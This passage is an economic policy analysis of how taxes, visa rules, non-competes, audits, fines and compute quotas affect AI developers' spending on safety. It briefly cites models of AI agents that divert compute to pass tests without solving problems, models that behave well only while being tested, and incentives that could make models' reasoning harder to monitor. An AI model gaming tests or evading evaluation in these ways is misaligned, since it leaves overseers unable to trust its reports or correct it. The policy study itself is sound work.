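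The final step, from more money to more safety, is the weakest. If Anthropic spent an extra $1 billion on compute and divided it as it divided its compute spending in mid-2026, about $44 million would go to safety. The government would give up nearly $23 in tax revenue for each extra dollar of safety compute, and most of the rest would pay for capability research and serving customers. Anthropic could choose to give safety a larger share of the new money, but an ordinary tax cut wouldn't require it to.

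The argument is stronger for a developer that is short of cash, and there is evidence from other industries that companies under financial strain have more accidents. But such a developer probably has no taxable profit, so a lower profit tax wouldn't help it. Google and Meta would benefit, but they already have plenty of money for safety. By the same reasoning, a moderate rise in profit taxes would be unlikely to force any of these companies to cut safety work.

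### Taxes on electricity, tokens and data centres

Developers that make a loss still have to pay a levy on what they use or sell. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports that Representative Greg Casar gives this as a reason to tax AI directly, because workers might lose their jobs before AI companies show a profit.

Most such levies are still proposals, but Virginia's lawmakers approved a surtax on data centres' electricity in June 2026 (TaxProf Blog, *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*, 2026). Thomson Reuters describes a similar federal bill. Casar's own bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's plan would tax data centres' revenue (Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, *Proposal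 for the Taxation of Data Centers*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would take shares in AI companies instead of cash (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026).

| Levy | What it taxes | Rate | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia surtax | Electricity used in data centres | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year for two years | Law | TaxProf Blog |
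| H.R. 10102 | Electricity used in data centres | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill | Thomson Reuters |
| H.R. 10044 | Value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever yields more | From 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Bill | Osmonbekov |
| Wyden plan | Revenue of data-centre operators | Low single digits | White paper | Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff |
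| Sanders plan | Shares in AI companies with annual AI sales of $200 million or more | 50%, once | Proposal | AP |

The federal proposals may get more attention in 2027, when Democrats control both houses of Congress, but President Trump could veto them.

Virginia's surtax is too small to have much effect on safety spending. It would add about 1.7 cents an hour to the cost of running a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, or 0.6 percent of a $3 hourly rent. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which costs the state about three times as much as the surtax can raise, so data centres there still get a net subsidy.

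The token tax would cost more. If all of Anthropic's revenue had counted, a 3 percent tax would have come to about $0.49 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the estimated $0.39 billion cost of its safety compute. Customers might bear part of this through higher prices. The tax would also make serving customers less attractive, so a developer might move compute from that to safety or capabilities research.

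How the government defines a token would matter too. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how one would identify a single token. If a tax counted every token a model processed, it would also apply to monitors that read agents' work and to the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Developers would save money by monitoring agents less and designing models that reason without writing it out, which could make the models harder to monitor. H.R. 10044 uses the value of tokens rather than their number, so this problem would depend on whether officials assigned a value to tokens that no customer bought.

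Wyden's plan explicitly covers compute that a company uses internally. A company that runs models in its own data centre may charge nobody for the compute, so officials would set a minimum taxable revenue based on the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. This rule would also cover data centres that mainly serve a company spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spent more than $8 billion in six months. The tax would therefore fall on both safety and capability research, in proportion to the compute each uses.

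A tax on revenue can take a large share of profit when margins are thin. The Cato Institute (2026) gives the example of a data centre with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin, or $33 million in profit. A 3 percent tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. The operator would try to pass this cost on to the developers that rent its chips, but might not recover all of it.

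Economists disagree about whether to tax compute. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that such a tax does badly by the usual standards of public finance, which favour taxes that reduce output as little as possible. He allows that it might make sense for someone who wants less AI. A tax could also be justified if each additional chip adds to a danger to people other than its buyer, because some of the output lost to the tax would not have been worth the risk.

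Sanders' plan has a different effect because companies would hand over stock rather than cash. The existing owners would receive half of future profits and bear half of future costs, much as under a fully deductible 50 percent profit tax. Any loss they couldn't share with the government would weigh twice as much in their decisions, relative to profits. A public commission would also use its voting shares to block decisions it considered harmful. If it voted against careless releases, the policy would affect safety through control of the company rather than through prices.

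### Charging for installed capacity

The price of a risk that others bear is the subject of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to something the owner never wanted, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, X, the higher the probability q of a loss that hits everyone:

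q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

The constant ξ sets how fast the risk rises. A single firm is too small to affect q noticeably, so it ignores the risk that its own investment adds. It also ignores that investment by all firms pushes up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. For both reasons, firms in the basic version install too much capacity. In one numerical example they choose a capacity of 1, while about 0.86 would be best for people overall.

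Pinter then adds a second industry and considers a charge on each unit of capacity a firm installs, with the revenue returned to households. In the example, agents in sector 1 divert about 61 percent of their capacity and those in sector 2 divert 0.25 percent. The table gives the change per unit of charge, starting from no charge.

| | Charge on sector 1 only | Charge on sector 2 only | Same charge on both |
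|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in sector 1 | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Capacity in sector 2 | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total capacity diverted | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

A charge on sector 2 alone does harm. When that sector produces less, sector 1's goods become less scarce and their price falls, so agents in sector 1 have less reason to do useful work. The same charge on both sectors helps because the gain in sector 1 is larger than the loss in sector 2. Charging both sectors helped in all 27 combinations of agents' incentives that Pinter tried. But a charge on both equal to 10 percent of the average cost of adding capacity improves welfare only as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption would.

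In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. This is the model's closest equivalent to safety spending. Welfare rises if firms together move a little money from capacity to verification. It may not rise if they buy more verification and keep the same capacity, because useful production grows, wages rise and agents again have more reason to divert.

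A developer pays a capacity charge when it installs chips and owes nothing more when it uses them, so an additional safety check incurs no extra tax. A levy on each hour of compute or each token would make every check more expensive. A capacity charge could still leave safety teams with less compute if the company has fewer chips to share.

Pinter's results are weak evidence about frontier developers. The firms in his model use AI agents to produce goods and don't race to build better AI. The two-sector numbers are illustrative, and Pinter says setting real tax rates for each sector would require precise calibration. For the one-sector version, he asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion and little added risk for now.

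### One tax rate for developers who disagree

A charge on compute also has to influence developers who disagree about the danger. As Gan notes, Guerreiro and co-authors showed in 2023 that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ.

Suppose, for example, that a training run would cause expected harm of $50 million to its developer and $50 million to everyone else. A developer that estimates this correctly already counts its own $50 million, so a $50 million tax makes it consider the full $100 million. A developer that sees no danger counts only the tax, so it would go ahead with a run worth $70 million to it despite the $100 million in expected harm. Raising the tax to $100 million would stop that run, but the first developer would then count $150 million and cancel a run worth $130 million, even though that run would be worth more than the harm it was expected to cause.

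The tax rate that suits the careful developer is too low for the careless one, so no single rate works for both. A government could charge each developer a different rate only if it knew what each believed, and developers would have an incentive to claim whichever belief brought the lower tax.

### Spending the revenue on safety

Charles Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Such a tax wouldn't need to change developers' decisions to be useful, and a rate low enough to leave their behaviour almost unchanged could still raise a great deal. The Senate staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. If half of that buys chips, a 1 percent tax would raise $3.5 billion a year, more than four times the estimated annual cost of Anthropic's safety compute.

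Revenue would also grow as developers bought more chips, but it might not grow fast enough. In the earlier example with θ = 1.5, a tenfold rise in performance compute required about 32 times as much safety compute. A tax at a constant rate would raise only about ten times as much money if chip prices stayed the same, so the government would have to increase the rate as systems improved.

If developers cut their own safety spending by 50 cents for each dollar of grants, the $3.5 billion would raise total safety spending by only $1.75 billion. This is less of a risk with grants to universities and independent groups, which have no capability budget to move money into, but some of their research would need access to frontier models that only the developers can provide.

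So far, politicians have mostly proposed spending the money on things other than safety research. Casar's bill would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care, and Sanders' fund would make payments to every American and support public services. Wyden's staff asked for comments on how to use the revenue, with priority for people harmed by AI's economic effects. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", also with money from the industry, but Tax Foundation notes that he hasn't specified which tax would pay for it. If Congress reserved billions of dollars for safety research, much of the money could at first go to higher pay for the few people already able to do the work.

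## Wages, visas and the supply of safety researchers

When employers compete for the same few safety researchers, their pay rises, and safety work costs more. Higher pay also makes capability research more expensive, but by less if a larger share of its budget goes to chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that labour accounts for 60 percent of the cost of safety work and compute for 40 percent, while capability research is 20 percent labour and 80 percent compute. If compute prices rise by 25 percent, safety work costs 10 percent more and capability research 20 percent more, so safety work becomes about 8 percent cheaper relative to capability research (1.10/1.20 ≈ 0.92). If wages rise by 25 percent instead, safety work costs 15 percent more and capability research 5 percent more, so safety work becomes about 10 percent more expensive relative to capability research (1.15/1.05 ≈ 1.10).

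The amount of safety work also depends on how much work the developer's budget can buy. Suppose the developer has a fixed budget of $1 billion and at first spends $100 million on safety. The table shows the results if each 1 percent change in the relative price shifts the ratio of safety to capability work by 0.5 percent (a weak response) or 2 percent (a strong response).

| | Compute prices up 25% | Wages up 25% |
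|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety work relative to capability research | −8% | +10% |
| Safety work, weak response | −13% | −9% |
| Capability research, weak response | −16% | −5% |
| Safety work, strong response | −2% | −20% |
| Capability research, strong response | −17% | −4% |

If a developer moves little money between safety and other work when their relative costs change, more expensive compute reduces safety work by more than higher wages do. Compute takes up about three-quarters of the whole budget, so when its price rises the developer can afford much less of everything, even though safety work becomes cheaper relative to other work. Higher wages reduce safety work by more only if the developer readily moves money between the two.

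### What Anthropic's accounts suggest about the mix

Anthropic has said that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power, which fits the example, but it gave no figures. Its accounts allow a rough check. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, including $1.711 billion in the latest quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, which leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half. In that half, it used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If half of the personnel spending went to research, labour made up about 21 percent of research costs. Most of that research was capability work, so the 20 percent in the example looks reasonable.

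Labour's true share of research costs may be higher because the accounts leave out some of what employees earned. Anthropic promises staff stock that they receive only if they stay and the company goes public. If it had gone public on 30 June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion of pay, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Adding all of that to the first half would raise labour's share to about a third, though employees probably earned some of it earlier.

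The split between labour and compute is harder to estimate for safety work because Anthropic hasn't published the size or pay of its safety teams. The company has about 5,300 staff and spent an average of $322,000 on each in the latest quarter, including stock, benefits and payroll taxes. At that rate, and with the earlier estimate of $0.39 billion for half a year's safety compute, labour would make up 60 percent of safety spending only if about 900 people, or 17 percent of the staff, worked on safety. With 300 people, labour's share would be about 33 percent, and a 25 percent wage rise would increase the cost of safety work relative to capability research by only about 3 percent.

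Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much of their AI research spending goes to labour and how much to capital, and how researchers spend their time. Publishing this data separately for safety and capability research would show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

### Visa fees and quotas

There appears to be no published study of how a visa rule, a limit on non-compete clauses or a wage tax changed a frontier developer's safety effort. Any estimate of their effects therefore rests on reasoning about how the policies work and on rough arithmetic.

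The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and the fees usually total $2,000 to $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee*. In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 fee for certain new applications, mainly those for people outside the United States.

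Courts have disagreed about whether Trump could impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026. In July, an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). Trump extended the fee for another year in September. Court orders still blocked its collection in late October (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, 2026).

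The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate, broader fee of about $103,000. Employers would pay it for every application that counts towards the annual quota, including those for foreign students already in the United States, who were mostly exempt from the first fee. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta, has asked the government to withdraw the proposal. If both fees took effect, an employer could owe more than $203,000 for one person.

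Even that would add little to a frontier developer's costs. At Anthropic's recent rate, an average employee costs about $3.9 million over three years, the usual length of a first H-1B visa, so the two fees together would add about 5 percent. If the developer paid both fees for every employee, safety work in the earlier example would become only about 2 percent more expensive relative to capability research, and few employees need them. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. A $100,000 fee for each would have cost $21.9 million, equal to 1.3 percent of the company's personnel bill for the latest quarter.

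Quotas could matter more than fees because a developer that can't get a visa for a researcher can't bring them to the United States at any price. The government used to choose applications at random but now gives higher-paid jobs better odds. Registrations fell by nearly 40 percent after that change, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. With fewer competing applications and better odds for high salaries, a frontier developer may now find it easier to hire a foreign researcher than it did when selection was random.

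The changes are less favourable to small organisations that study AI safety independently. If a nonprofit pays a researcher $120,000 a year, a $100,000 fee adds 28 percent to three years' salary. US law exempts universities and many nonprofit research groups from the quota, so the proposed fee wouldn't apply to them. The $100,000 fee would apply if the courts restored it and the researcher were abroad. Frontier developers might not notice a change in their own budgets, but they could have fewer outside evaluators and fewer trained people to hire later.

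A developer can also employ the researcher in another country. For a profitable company such as Google, having to spread the tax deduction for foreign research over fifteen years raises the after-tax cost of $100 of research from $79 to about $87.50, at an interest rate of 8 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI currently owe no profit tax, so they lose little by hiring abroad.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified employees. Companies list almost any risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic has lost any researchers. Anthropic also warns of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" in response to its public positions on AI regulation. Hindustan Times notes that the filing doesn't establish that the government has taken any such action. Such action would give developers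 a reason to say less about safety in public, regardless of its effect on their research budgets.

Visas also affect how freely employees can object. An H-1B worker who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A researcher on an H-1B therefore risks more than a citizen by quitting, or threatening to quit, over a careless release.

### Non-compete clauses

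A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all of them, so a national ban would change little for these companies' staff there. The Federal Trade Commission adopted such a ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. A ban could matter more in Britain, where Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff to non-competes of up to a year.

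Limits on these clauses could affect safety in several ways:

- Researchers who can move freely have more power to press their employer for safety. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he joined Anthropic the same month and continued his alignment research there.
- People who change jobs carry knowledge with them. Safety methods that spread this way make every developer's systems safer, but capability methods spread too, which helps rivals catch up and can make the race more intense.
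- Employers that can't stop staff from leaving have to pay more to keep them. If safety work relies more on people, higher pay raises its relative cost.

The net effect of limiting non-competes is uncertain. The case for limits is strongest for safety researchers, whose methods are useful to rivals but don't help them build more powerful systems. A government could restrict a ban to staff who work mainly on safety, but employers would then have a reason to classify those staff as something else.

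Stock pay can keep employees from leaving even where non-competes are void. Most of Anthropic's stock awards require four years of service, and employees who resign generally give up the part they haven't yet earned. On 30 June, the company had yet to record $23.7 billion of the cost of these awards, or roughly $4.5 million per current employee. A safety researcher who is legally free to join a more careful rival may therefore lose millions of dollars by doing so, unless the rival covers the loss.

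### Taxes on wages and taxes on compute

American employers pay a 6.2 percent Social Security tax on the first $184,500 of each employee's pay in 2026 and a 1.45 percent Medicare tax on all of it. They pay no equivalent federal tax on compute. The payroll taxes on a $1.2 million salary come to about $29,000, or 2.4 percent, while the rate on a $150,000 salary is 7.65 percent. An independent safety group paying the lower salary therefore faces about three times the tax rate of a frontier developer paying the higher one.

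Abolishing the employer's share would make safety work in the example only about 1 percent cheaper relative to capability research. The effect could be smaller, because employers may already recover part of the tax by paying lower wages.

Some politicians want to tax AI because it may replace workers. A government could do this by taxing compute and cutting wage taxes. If it abolished the employer's share of wage taxes and raised compute prices by 10 percent, safety work would become almost 5 percent cheaper relative to capability research. About four-fifths of that change would come from the compute tax. The developer would have less money overall, because it would save little on wages and pay much more for compute.

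### When AI does the research

These calculations change as AI agents take over research, because employing an agent requires no visa, employment contract or payroll tax, but running it uses compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems.

Suppose AI agents take over half of the work people do in the earlier example, in both activities and at the same cost. Labour then makes up 30 percent of the cost of safety work and 10 percent of the cost of capability research. A 25 percent rise in compute prices now makes safety work about 4 percent cheaper relative to capability research, instead of 8 percent, and a 25 percent rise in wages makes it about 5 percent more expensive, instead of 10 percent. If agents did all the work, neither change would affect the relative cost.

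Agents may also be far cheaper than people. Wen and colleagues' agents cost roughly 15 percent as much as human safety researchers. If agents took over half of people's work at that cost, the total cost of safety work would fall by about 26 percent and that of capability research by about 9 percent. Safety work would become 19 percent cheaper relative to capability research, a much larger change than any visa fee or payroll tax considered here would cause.

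However, cheap research labour increases the demand for chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research labour, which here includes both people and AI, raises the rate of progress by 46 percent if the number of chips stays the same. Doubling the chips as well doubles the rate. A developer whose AI agents multiply its research labour therefore has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that, once this extra compute is counted separately, AI explains less than half of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, compared with the 80 percent estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

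The exponents are assumptions, and they describe progress in AI software generally. The equivalent formula for safety research could be very different, especially if people have to check most of what the agents produce. Bowkis and colleagues expect this checking to be harder in alignment research than in capability research. If a hundred agents produce more results than ten experienced researchers can judge, adding agents achieves little. A visa refusal that kept out an eleventh researcher could then slow safety work more than it would today, even though wages would be a much smaller share of the budget.

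## Rules aimed at safety: spending floors, tests, audits and fines

A visa fee or a chip tariff affects safety work only by changing its cost or what a developer can afford. A government can also order developers to do safety work, check that they have done it, or penalise them if they haven't. These rules apply to different things, and a developer can satisfy any of them without making its systems safer.

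### What a rule can attach to

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information such as its plan for handling dangerous abilities. They cost little and let outsiders compare the plan with what the company does. But they give the company a reason to promise less, because a vague plan is easier to follow than a strict one.

Testing rules require evaluations or outside audits. A developer can choose an easy test or a lenient examiner, and a model that detects the test may behave well only during the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to test for loss of control, or even for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Under the framework, a federal body, CAISI, would develop the methods later with the companies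 it would be evaluating.

A spending floor, or minimum safety share, requires a developer to devote at least a set fraction of its compute or budget to safety. The developer could meet it by relabelling existing projects or by running the same evaluation many times.

Permission rules bar a company from training or releasing a model until it has shown that the risk is low enough. Unlike disclosure rules, they can force a costly delay. But a rule about release doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, and a company may persuade the assessor that a dangerous model is safe.

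Penalties and rewards can both encourage the wrong behaviour. A fine for each reported incident gives staff a reason to report fewer. Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, as introduced in 2026, would have let developers earn protection from liability for some mass-casualty disasters largely by publishing safety and transparency reports, provided they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

### What the laws and the accord require

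None of the measures in this table is a spending floor.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
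| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
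| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

California requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but mostly lets the company decide how cautious that framework is. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's compute, for example, cost about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026.

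The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 included a permission rule, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and kept the duties to publish and report.

The EU's fines can be much larger. The maximum, 3% of revenue, would be more for Anthropic than the estimated cost of its safety compute. The EU AI Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, not just describe them. It doesn't say how much they must spend on this, and a large maximum fine matters only if companies expect the European Commission to use it.

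Official figures are a poor guide to what compliance costs a frontier developer. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that making an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000 comply would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate covers products such as recruitment software and predates the rules on general-purpose models.

The White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

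Under the accord's wording, a weak control would also pass the audit if it worked as the company intended. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the outside auditor assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". However, the accord states that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

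An executive order of 2 June also asks companies to give the federal government a month's access to models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews is voluntary, and the White House had not published it by 9 September, when a coalition asked it to do so (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

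A federal law could also weaken the existing rules. The proposed framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised would override state AI laws. If Congress passed the override before the federal duties were ready, California's and New York's rules could lapse with nothing to replace them.

### Why a developer might pay for safety anyway

Developers have some reason to invest in safety even without rules, because their business customers lose money when a model misbehaves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's. But each agency bargains with the provider over the price of access, and it will pay more for a model that causes fewer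 such problems. The provider therefore earns part of what its safety work saves its customers.

The provider's share of its customers' savings may be too small to justify extra safety training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training would cost the provider $10 million and save its customers $15 million in total. If the provider can bargain for only half of the saving, it would earn just $7.5 million from the training, so it skips it. The customers would gain by paying for the training together, but each negotiates alone. The provider invests even less if it charges by the token than if it charges a flat fee on top of running costs, because a higher price per token also makes customers use the model less.

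The customers can add safety training of their own. While they do, the total amount of safety training behind each firm's model, N, is:

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b measures the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, A is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a unit of safety training, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 0.5, an illustrative value, and higher fines double b, each firm's model gets 59 percent more safety training and has 21 percent fewer preventable accidents.

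A subsidy that halves λ has the same effect on training as the higher fines, because only the ratio b/λ matters. The higher fines make accidents rarer but double the cost of each, so a firm's total accident bill rises by 59 percent, and some firms might decide not to use AI at all. The subsidy instead raises firms' profits, and taxpayers cover half the cost of the training.

An audit that enforces a minimum level of safety changes nothing if the minimum is below what the provider already does. If the minimum is higher, the provider invests more and its customers may cut back on their own training, but the total doesn't fall. A very strict minimum could make the provider leave the market.

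Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, which no real regulator does. The model also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice. This exclusion matters a great deal for frontier developers, because a travel agency will pay to avoid lawsuits from its own customers but not to prevent a disaster that mostly harms people who have never dealt with it.

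### Fines and rewards in a race

Customers don't give developers an incentive to prevent disasters, so a penalty would have to provide it. Jensen and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example with θ = 0.5, two identical developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If any developer that caused a disaster were fined half the value of the prize, each would spend about 87 percent more on safety, and its chance of avoiding disaster would rise to about 85 percent. This calculation extends the model beyond what Jensen and colleagues reported and assumes developers are certain they would have to pay the fine.

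A fine for causing a disaster might never be paid. The disaster could bankrupt the company, and after an irreversible loss of control over AI there might be no court to impose the fine. Regulators can avoid this problem by penalising failures they can see beforehand, such as a skipped test or a missing monitor, but these penalties work only if the tests and monitors reduce the risk.

Developers can also punish or reward one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a race between teams that either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Safe teams pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s. With probability p, an unsafe team suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

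Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast. If every team ignores safety, each can expect to gain 1.5 × (1 − p), compared with 1 if every team is careful. So when p is below a third, the teams are all better off being unsafe. When p is above 78 percent, the danger is great enough that teams choose safety without encouragement. Between those values, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but the unsafe choice spreads because an unsafe team beats a safe one to the prize.

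A safe team can slow an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, though this slows the safe team too. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. When the risk was in the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards did, and it could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. When the risk was below a third, highly efficient punishment suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited all the teams, whereas rewards never did. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this work, also warns that unconditional sanctions can over-regulate useful innovation.

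The case against punishing low-risk developers depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the unsafe team. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as a safe team would have earned, unsafe development would be best overall only when the probability of disaster, p, was below 20 percent instead of 33. The harm to outsiders from frontier AI could be far larger, which would shrink the range of p where unsafe development is best almost to nothing.

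The results apply only loosely to government policy, because rival teams provide the incentives in the model, and those incentives change how fast a team moves rather than how much money it has. A required waiting period before release would resemble the model's punishment more closely than a fine would.

### A minimum share of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule requiring US companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. To stop companies from disguising research as service to customers, the rule would forbid them to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others.

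In mid-2026 Anthropic gave roughly 4.4 percent of its compute to safety and about 27 percent to customers. To comply, it would have to increase the safety share almost sixfold and more than double the customer share. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do no harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rule seemed to work. Anthropic could reach 5 percent by increasing its safety compute by about 14 percent, if all of its current safety work counted.

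Gan models one company during the takeoff period, when AI takes over its own development, and asks whether extra compute for safety should be taken from customers or from capability research. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. As in Gan's race model, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent.

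Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its proposal, and assumed the split of compute. The model calculates a scenario from these inputs and doesn't test whether they are right.

A regulator in the model may reduce the value of customers' services by at most 11.5 percent over the period. That value grows with the square root of the compute customers get, so the regulator can cut their share from 45 to about 35.2 percent:

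1 − √(0.352/0.45) ≈ 0.115

The safety share then rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so safety learning speeds up by only 36 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent.

Moving the safety work earlier helps more. The best schedule that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety and returns to 5 percent about halfway through the growth in capability. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, and customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and compute is scarcer. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. A law that fixed one percentage for the whole period would give up that gain.

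If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the same schedule lowers it to 14 percent. Gan adds up the danger over time into a total, H, and calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). The schedule cuts H by about 49 percent in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The final chance of catastrophe therefore depends on the starting chance, which is an assumption.

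### Customers or capability research

Taking the compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn. In the baseline, the benefit of that extra time outweighs the longer exposure to danger. Starting from the constant 14.8 percent safety share, another percentage point of safety compute cuts the danger by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research.

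The disadvantage is that each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for the best models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. If customers could use all of that compute straight away, their share would jump to 95 percent, so they would lose a lot by waiting. They would then lose 68 percent more from a point taken from research than from a point taken from them directly, which outweighs the 25 percent advantage. If customers could never use more than their original 45 percent, they would lose about 6 percent less from a point taken from research, and research would be the better source on both counts.

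The next unit of safety compute should come from customers' share if they could use more than 63.5 percent of compute once the period ended, and from capability research if they could use less.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a company already spends more than 64 percent of its compute on capability research, losing a little slows it less, and research is the better source no matter how much compute customers could use later. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where, according to the company's accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone might still be below 64 percent. The threshold also rises if the regulator asks customers to give up more. Once they give up about 30 percent of the value of their services, research becomes the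 better source even if they could use all the freed compute.

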